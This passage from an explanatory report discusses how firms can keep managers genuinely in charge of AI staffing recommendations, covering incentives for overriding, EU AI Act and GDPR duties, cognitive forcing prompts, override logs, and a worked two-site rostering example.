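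The Australian doctrine holds commanders accountable even for failures that were not their fault, which seems at odds with Elish, but commanders have the authority to change how their unit works. According to the doctrine, most errors come from misunderstood expectations or from a gap between what people can do and what others expect of them, and punishment fixes neither. A reasonable test for a firm is whether the person who takes the blame could have changed whatever failed. In the certificate accident, that person would have to be someone who could have had the data added or stopped the use of the software at site B.

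### What the decision-maker gains or loses

Even a manager with full authority may use it badly if their own interests differ from the firm's. Consider a manager who thinks the recommendation may be wrong and has an alternative in mind. Overriding makes sense for them only if the chance that they are right is greater than

(cost of a mistaken override) ÷ (cost of a mistaken override + cost of a missed error).

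In the earlier example, the firm lost 10 worker-hours when the manager missed an error and 2 when the manager made a mistaken override, so the firm wants an override whenever the manager has at least a 17 per cent chance of being right. The table compares this threshold with those of two managers, using invented figures for the blame each would personally bear for each mistake.

| Whose costs | Mistaken override | Missed error | Override if the chance of being right is above |
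|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| A manager judged on compliance | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| A manager judged on late orders in one area | 1 | 19 | 5% |

A manager who is judged on compliance can blame the software if the recommended plan fails, but not if an override fails, so they will accept plans they think are probably wrong. Amazon's planners risked creating this incentive by counting fewer manual interventions as a success. A manager who is judged on late orders will ask for extra people at the slightest suspicion that the plan is understaffed, because the idle hours are charged to someone else's budget. Even if the two managers had the same knowledge and skill, the first would look over-reliant and the second stubborn.

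### Who should make the final decision?

The person who decides must bear, or at least answer for, all of the plan's gains and losses. If the two-site firm starts from its best plan, moving one person from B to A gives A's manager 10 more parts an hour but reduces the firm's output by 8 finished goods. Neither site's manager should therefore have the final say on the split. The lowest-ranking person responsible for both sites should decide, because anyone below them has a reason to favour one site and anyone above them is further from the facts.

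Even that person may not know about the late truck or the new crew. The two site managers do, so they have to act as the staff and pass on the information the software lacks. Vego's complaint also applies here. If the operations manager sees only a finished plan and a one-line summary, the firm has moved approval up a level, but the operations manager still isn't judging the plan.

If a conveyor stops, for example, the shift manager has to move people at once and can't wait for a busy operations manager. A firm could let shift managers reassign people freely within their own site but have the operations manager decide any moves between sites. The operations manager would also set those limits and decide whether to use the software at all on an unusual day. This division follows from the incentives and from who has what information, but none of the experiments or field studies described so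 far has compared decision-makers at different levels.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) also requires more than naming a responsible person. Under Article 14, developers of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, an employer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using it.

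These duties closely match the premises about noticing a conflict and having the power to act, but they don't guarantee that anyone judges a particular plan. An employer could train a manager and give them an override button, and the manager could still accept every roster without reading it.

The duties apply only to high-risk systems, and much staffing software may not qualify. Annex III of the Act lists systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or on personal traits or characteristics, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A program that uses an order forecast and a standard of 30 units an hour to recommend five packers probably falls outside this entry, because it doesn't assign tasks to specific people. A program that sends one worker to the loading dock because her measured pace is higher than her colleagues' fits the entry well. Assigning people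 by certificate is harder to classify, because a certificate is a qualification and arguably not a personal trait. Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk category because they do only narrow or preparatory work, but systems that profile people can't use this exemption. A firm could therefore become subject to the duties by turning on a feature that recommends which workers to assign as well as how many.

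The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Check the box!* cites legal scholars who argue that a human must actively assess the case, not just passively approve the decision. Setting a headcount of five is not a decision about any individual, but choosing which five people must work every Saturday night might be covered if the effect on them is serious enough. In that case, a manager who signs the plan without reading it might not satisfy the law.

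## Which designs keep the final decision in human hands?

A manager with the authority to change a plan still has to notice what is wrong with it. Firms can make this easier by how they design the software and the routine around it. The best-supported measure in production planning is to let people tell the software what they know before it calculates a plan. Most tests of prompts and explanations come from other fields, and there is little evidence for several other measures that seem sensible.

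### Planning before looking

One design hides the recommendation until the manager has recorded their own plan, which can be as short as a headcount for each site. The manager then sees both plans and decides. Because the manager commits first, they can't anchor on the software's number. The firm also gets a record of what the manager would have done alone, which most workplaces lack.

A large gap between the two plans can serve as an alarm. In an earlier example, the software's headcount error had a standard deviation of 1 person on an ordinary day and 4 on a disrupted one, while the manager's was always 2. If the errors are independent, the gap between the two headcounts has a standard deviation of

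√(1² + 2²) = 2.2 people on an ordinary day and √(4² + 2²) = 4.5 on a disrupted one.

Suppose the manager investigates whenever the gap is more than four people. With normally distributed errors, the manager would investigate 7 per cent of ordinary days and 37 per cent of disrupted ones. If one day in ten is disrupted, that is about one day in ten overall, and more than a third of the days investigated are disrupted. The manager still misses most disrupted days. Investigating gaps of more than two people would catch 65 per cent of them, but would also mean investigating 37 per cent of ordinary days.

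Bad advice can still sway people who commit to their own answer first. The pathology experts described earlier gave their own estimates before seeing the AI's, and wrong advice still moved some of them to the wrong side of the threshold. Committing first also takes time, so a manager can do it for one plan per shift but not for a new plan every three minutes.

### Questions that force a second look

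Researchers call design features that interrupt automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing functions". Examples include requiring managers to record their own plan first or to answer a question before the "accept" button works. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared such features with simply showing an explanation beside each recommendation. The forcing functions reduced over-reliance significantly more, but the designs that helped people perform better were not the ones they trusted and preferred. Participants with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more than others.

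Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, summarises an experiment in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing devices failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition, meaning those less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking. Prompts may therefore be least effective for managers with the same trait, even though they need the most help.

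The wording of the question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI showed its proposed steps and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

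The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to people's mental load. Combining them with what-if questions may have been useless or even harmful. Yet users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a firm that chose its prompts by asking managers which they liked could easily choose the less effective kind.

This experiment is more relevant than those with yes-or-no advice because a staffing plan is also a set of steps that rest on assumptions. A manager who is asked "What has to be true for 11 people to work at site B?" might think of the workers' certificates, while "What happens if B has 10 people instead?" leads to arithmetic that the software has already done. However, the participants were reviewing writing and didn't have to phone a yard to check an assumption.

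Prompts can also make people accept more advice. In an experiment by Goodwin (2000), which Azani and colleagues summarise, one method was to ask forecasters whether they wanted to change each statistical forecast, with "no" as the default. Another was to require a reason for any change. Both increased people's use of the software's forecasts.

Requiring managers to give a reason for each override would suit a firm whose managers reject too many good plans, but it could also deter justified overrides. The manager in an earlier example made 90 mistaken overrides, which wasted 2 worker-hours each, and 40 justified ones, which saved 10 each. If the requirement deterred half of both kinds, the firm would save 90 worker-hours and lose 200. Under a fairer rule, managers would give one fact they had checked, whether they accepted the plan or changed it.

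### When explanations help

Explanations often fail to stop people from blindly accepting AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In other experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Romeo and Conti found that very technical explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, and that very simple ones can too, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They see more promise in designs that get people to verify the answer for themselves.

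In the packing warehouse, the software could explain its recommendation as "1,200 units at 30 an hour is 40 person-hours, which is five people." The manager can confirm the arithmetic in seconds, but the explanation doesn't show that more trailers have arrived. A list of the forecast's inputs would be more useful, as it was in the experiments on naive advice weighting. A manager who sees that trailers are not on the list can phone the yard to check.

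*AI Watchdog* reports that showing people part of an AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. It also describes a data analysis system that broke a task into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit, which made the results easier to verify and steer. A staffing screen could similarly let a manager lower the assumed rate from 30 units an hour to 25 for a crew of newcomers and see the new headcount.

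Showing a forecast's uncertainty has a less predictable effect. Azani and colleagues describe an experiment by Leffrang and Müller in which people who saw the uncertainty on a graph were less inclined to accept the system's suggestions and considered the forecasts less valuable. General scepticism helps when the forecast is wrong but does harm when it is right.

### Several plans, with their effects on every site

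Software can also present a few plans instead of one and show how each would affect every site. In the two-site firm, a screen that shows only "188 units handled" leaves out the 92 parts an hour that would pile up at A. If the screen also shows finished goods, unfinished parts and the number of people at each site, the manager can see who the plan would leave worse off.

More information can make planning harder, though. Azani and colleagues' review includes a warning that separate planning programs may produce contradictory plans, which people then have to compare by hand, a slow and error-prone task. It also reports that forecasts can get worse when people have more information, such as nine data points instead of one. In another experiment, forecasters who received optimistic or pessimistic scenarios along with past data strayed further from the best forecast. Two or three clearly different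 plans are probably enough, though none of these experiments involved choosing between staffing plans for several sites.

A choice of plans also doesn't help when they all ignore the same limit. If the software has no certificate records, it may offer three plans that each assign too many people to B.

### Warnings and selective review

A staffing recommender can compare tomorrow's forecast with its records. If those records only cover days with 900 to 1,500 orders and the forecast is 1,900, it can warn the manager that its labour standards may not hold. It can also compare its own plan with the records. If the plan sends 11 people to B, which has never had more than ten, the software can point this out, giving the manager a reason to ask why B has never had more. The answer could reveal the certificate limit even though the software has no data on certificates.

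The warning depends on recorded data, however. A broken conveyor that nobody has entered into the system will not set it off. Software that watches too many measures will also raise too many alarms. If it checks 20 independent measures, and each gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18.

A manager who gets a pointless warning on nearly one in five ordinary days will probably start to ignore the warnings. None of the staffing or production studies described so far tested such warnings, so the case for them rests on reasoning rather than test results.

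Firms can use the same signals to decide which plans deserve a full review. Azani and colleagues cite Wiers and de Kok's advice to automate routine tasks and let people take the lead on complex decisions. Reviewing only the disrupted days came out better in the earlier calculation when the software was right 95 per cent of the time. A firm could require a review when a plan would move people between sites, go beyond past experience or differ greatly from the manager's own. Any plan that might put someone in danger needs a check, however ordinary it looks. Selective review lets through errors on days that seem ordinary.

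### Telling the software before it plans

Managers can tell the software what they know before it makes the plan, instead of correcting the plan afterwards. Aloysius, Brau and Siemsen tested a version of this called human-guided learning, according to a summary by the University of Arkansas. A person tells the software about an upcoming special event, such as a store promotion, and the software estimates its effect from past data. In a related method, the person also estimates how strong the effect will be.

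The researchers used data on more than 3 million events from a partner firm. According to the summary, human-guided learning was often among the most accurate methods, though not always the best. Both methods had clear advantages over other ways of combining people's judgement with an algorithm.

Suppose three past promotions raised the packing warehouse's orders by 15, 20 and 25 per cent. The manager marks tomorrow as a promotion day, and the software raises the forecast by the average, from 1,200 units to 1,440, which requires 48 person-hours, or six people. A manager who instead guessed at a 50 per cent rise would have rostered eight. The method uses the manager's knowledge that an event is coming without relying on a guess about its effect. It can't estimate the effect of a kind of event that has never happened before.

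The spare-parts trial, in which merchants changed the inputs to the inventory algorithm, also supports entering information early. Azani and colleagues report similar advice. Fransoo and Wiers argue that planners could change the system's parameters instead of its final plans if they get the feedback they need. Silva's algorithm separates hard constraints, which planners cannot change, from soft ones, which they can adjust. In a warehouse, a required certificate would be a hard constraint, and a preference for keeping teams together would be a soft one.

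A manual entry can do lasting damage if nobody removes it. Suppose the firm enters the limit of ten certified workers at B, and an eleventh worker qualifies a month later. If the old limit stays in the program, the firm loses 8 finished goods an hour on every shift until someone notices. Each manual entry therefore needs an owner and an end date. The software can also calculate the plan with and without the entry and display the difference, 88 goods an hour against 80. The manager can then see how much output the firm loses because of the limit, and how much it would gain by training someone.

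### A factory board and a telecom scheduler

In some systems, the software works out what is possible and the workers choose. *AI-Assisted Integrative Workforce and Capacity Management* (Perevalova, Oette and Findeisen, 2025) describes one for a manufacturer whose assembly workers already chose their own jobs from a physical planning board. The board had little room, soon went out of date, and could not check whether a worker was qualified for the job.

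The digital version follows the same routine. A worker signs in with a badge, and the software shows a ranked list of orders the worker can do. It leaves out orders that lack materials, need a broken machine or require a qualification that has expired, and any that would be unsafe for that worker, such as jobs with an adhesive they cannot tolerate. After the worker picks an order, an optimiser checks the choice against the rest of the factory's plan, including due dates and rest periods. If there is a conflict, the software shows the reason and offers alternatives, and a team leader can step in. The software logs every choice and change of settings. Planners handle exceptions, set priorities and look after the data instead of assigning daily jobs.

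Under this design, workers can choose freely, but only from the orders the software lists. The system updates qualifications once a day, so someone who passes a safety briefing in the morning may not see the newly permitted orders until the next day. Workers may not know when an order is missing from the list. Perevalova and colleagues present a concept and report no measured results.

The British telecoms company BT has used a similar idea at a much larger scale. In *AI in human resource management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization, Berg and Johnston (2025) cite BT's system as an example of scheduling software that supports workers' autonomy. They draw on a case study by Wang, Skeete and Owusu (2022) in *Understanding the implications of artificial intelligence on field service operations*.

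BT has more than 20,000 field engineers, who repair and maintain its network. For non-priority jobs, BT's software learns from past jobs, their results and engineers' notes, and gives each engineer a ranked list of jobs. Engineers choose from the list, plan their own routes and swap jobs with teammates through an app. BT built the software itself and involved the engineers in its design. However, the software filters out choices that would be too inefficient. Some parts of the business also fix the first job of the day, and others prioritise all of an engineer's tasks.

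Wang and colleagues report that productivity rose by 10 per cent and absence for mental health reasons fell by 36 per cent. These figures come from a case study, not a controlled trial, so other changes at BT could have contributed. One of the three researchers worked at BT and helped to develop the systems, and the team interviewed four programme leaders but no engineers. Even if the new system caused the whole improvement, the study can't separate the effect of choosing jobs from that of better recommendations or easier swaps.

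Berg and Johnston acknowledge that involving users lengthens development, and they describe a multinational that spent two years and many attempts on a recruitment system. They consider the time well spent because users can clarify the objective, judge whether the data suit it and point out conditions the programmers missed.

### Planted errors and practice by hand

Once software becomes reliable, a firm can't easily tell whether managers still catch its mistakes. If 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong, it takes about 2,000 to produce 20 errors. Planting known errors, as Yin and colleagues propose, would let the firm test managers sooner. With one planted error in every 20 recommendations, the firm gets 20 tests from 400 recommendations.

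Even then, the result is a rough estimate. If a manager catches 10 of the 20 errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. The firm can learn more by combining several managers' results and checking which kinds of error they miss.

Planted errors could also encourage algorithm aversion. A manager who keeps seeing bad plans might start to reject good ones, so the firm should reveal each planted error soon after the test.

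Practice without the tool addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about. On one shift in ten, for instance, the manager could plan alone while the software calculates a plan that nobody sees until the shift is over. If the software normally improves output by 2.4 per cent, this would lower average output by about 0.24 per cent. Replaying past shifts would not lower output, but the manager couldn't phone the yard to check what was happening. The argument for regular practice is plausible, but it comes from process control and medicine, and neither field shows how much practice a staffing planner needs.

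### A log that explains the overrides

A useful override log records the software's plan, the manager's first plan, the final plan, the reason for any difference, and what happened on the shift. The reasons show whether to fix the data, the objective or the manager's habits. If five managers write "not certified", the firm should add a certification constraint to the software.

Recording managers' reasons helped in the recruitment project that Berg and Johnston describe. The developers did not understand why managers chose particular candidates, so they asked the managers to write down their reasons and retrained the program on them. This didn't solve everything, and the firm eventually settled on a mix of human and machine judgement, with simpler methods that people could explain.

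Without a log, overrides can hide the faults of bad software. Azani and colleagues cite a case in which managers kept using a poor forecasting system because they could always overwrite its suggestions. Wang and colleagues found something similar in another BT system, which predicted whether a disused phone line would still work. When priorities changed, the operations unit sometimes added a later step to override the algorithm instead of updating it, and each added step made the process more complicated.

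The log should also cover changes to the software's settings. A senior developer told Wang and colleagues that someone at BT responsible for revenue could bring in more money by adjusting a threshold in the phone-line system. The change would also send out more engineers, and their managers would not know why. No individual recommendation would look like an override. In a staffing program, changing the penalty for a missing worker could similarly shift people from one site to another every day.

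A log of managers' reasons for overriding the software can reveal a wrong forecast or a missing limit, but the firm would still need a randomised trial to find out whether overrides help overall. Managers must also be able to record their reasons honestly. If the firm uses the log to punish them for disagreeing with the software, they will write whatever causes the least trouble, or stop overriding.

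### One procedure for a daily plan

These measures can fit into a single routine for the person responsible for both sites:

1. Enter known events and limits, each with an end date.
2. Write down a rough plan before seeing the software's.
3. Look at two or three recommended plans, with their effects on every site, the inputs used and a warning about anything unfamiliar.
4. Ask which assumption would ruin the preferred plan, and check it with someone who knows.
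5. Correct the inputs, run the software again and choose a plan, which need not be one of its recommendations.
6. Record the choice, the reason and the expected result, and compare them with what happens.

Planted errors and practice by hand would take place occasionally. On ordinary days the manager could do the first three steps and stop there if nothing looked wrong. The table shows the source of support for each measure. Nobody appears to have tested the whole routine.

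| Measure | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entering private information first | Tested in demand and stock planning | Human-guided learning, and the spare-parts trial |
| Choosing from a list of workable jobs | Used in staffing, without a controlled test | Wang and colleagues at BT; the factory system is a concept |
| Giving reasons for overrides | Tested in forecasting | Goodwin's experiment, which measured use of the forecasts |
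| Showing which inputs the software used | Tested in forecasting | The experiments on naive advice weighting |
| Showing several plans | Partly tested in forecasting | Extra scenarios and data sometimes made forecasts worse |
| Recording one's own plan first | Borrowed | Experiments on cognitive forcing |
| Questioning assumptions | Borrowed from writing tasks | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Reviewing only some plans | Borrowed from fact-checking | Agarwal and Moehring's experiment |
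| Planting errors | Borrowed from data labelling | Yin and colleagues' proposal |
| Practising without the tool | Borrowed from process control and medicine | Evidence of lost skill, not of a cure |
| Warning about unfamiliar conditions | Reasoning only | None from staffing |

Suppose the two-site firm's software still maximises units handled and has no certificate records. The operations manager knows of no special events and writes down 10 workers at A and 10 at B, the split that worked last month. The software recommends 14 and 6, and the screen shows that this plan would finish only 48 goods an hour and leave 92 parts piling up at A.

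The manager sees the pile-up and tells the software to maximise finished goods instead. It now recommends 9 people for A and 11 for B, with a forecast of 88 finished goods an hour and a warning that B has never had more than ten people. The manager asks B's supervisor what it would take to have 11 people work there, and learns that only ten workers hold the required certificate.

With a limit of ten entered for B, the software recommends 10 and 10. Output is 80 finished goods an hour, but A makes 100 parts, so 20 pile up. The program is keeping everyone busy because it still has the rule a + b = 20. The manager changes this to

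a + b ≤ 20.

Plans with 8, 9 or 10 people at A now tie, because B can finish only 80 parts an hour. The manager chooses 8 and releases the other two for certificate training with an outside instructor.

| Plan | Workers at A | Workers at B | In training | Finished goods per hour | Parts piling up per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recommendation | 14 | 6 | 0 | 48 | 92 |
| After correcting the objective | 9 | 11 | 0 | 88 forecast, 80 possible | 2 forecast, 10 actual |
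| After entering the certificate limit | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| The manager's decision | 8 | 10 | 2 | 80 | 0 |

The manager's first rough plan would also have finished 80 goods an hour. The routine gave useful work to two people who would otherwise have made spare parts, and it avoided the software's first plan, which would have lost 32 finished goods an hour. It also corrected the program, so the manager won't have to repeat most of this work tomorrow. Once one of the trainees qualifies, the firm can raise the limit and use the plan with 9 and 11. The second new certificate gives the firm cover if a certified worker leaves.

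The day's log entry contains the reason, "only ten certified at B", and the expected output, 80. If B finishes fewer than 80, the supervisor may explain that some of the ten are newly qualified and still slow. The engineers can then replace the standard rate of 8 with each worker's own pace, and should expect the two trainees to start slowly too.
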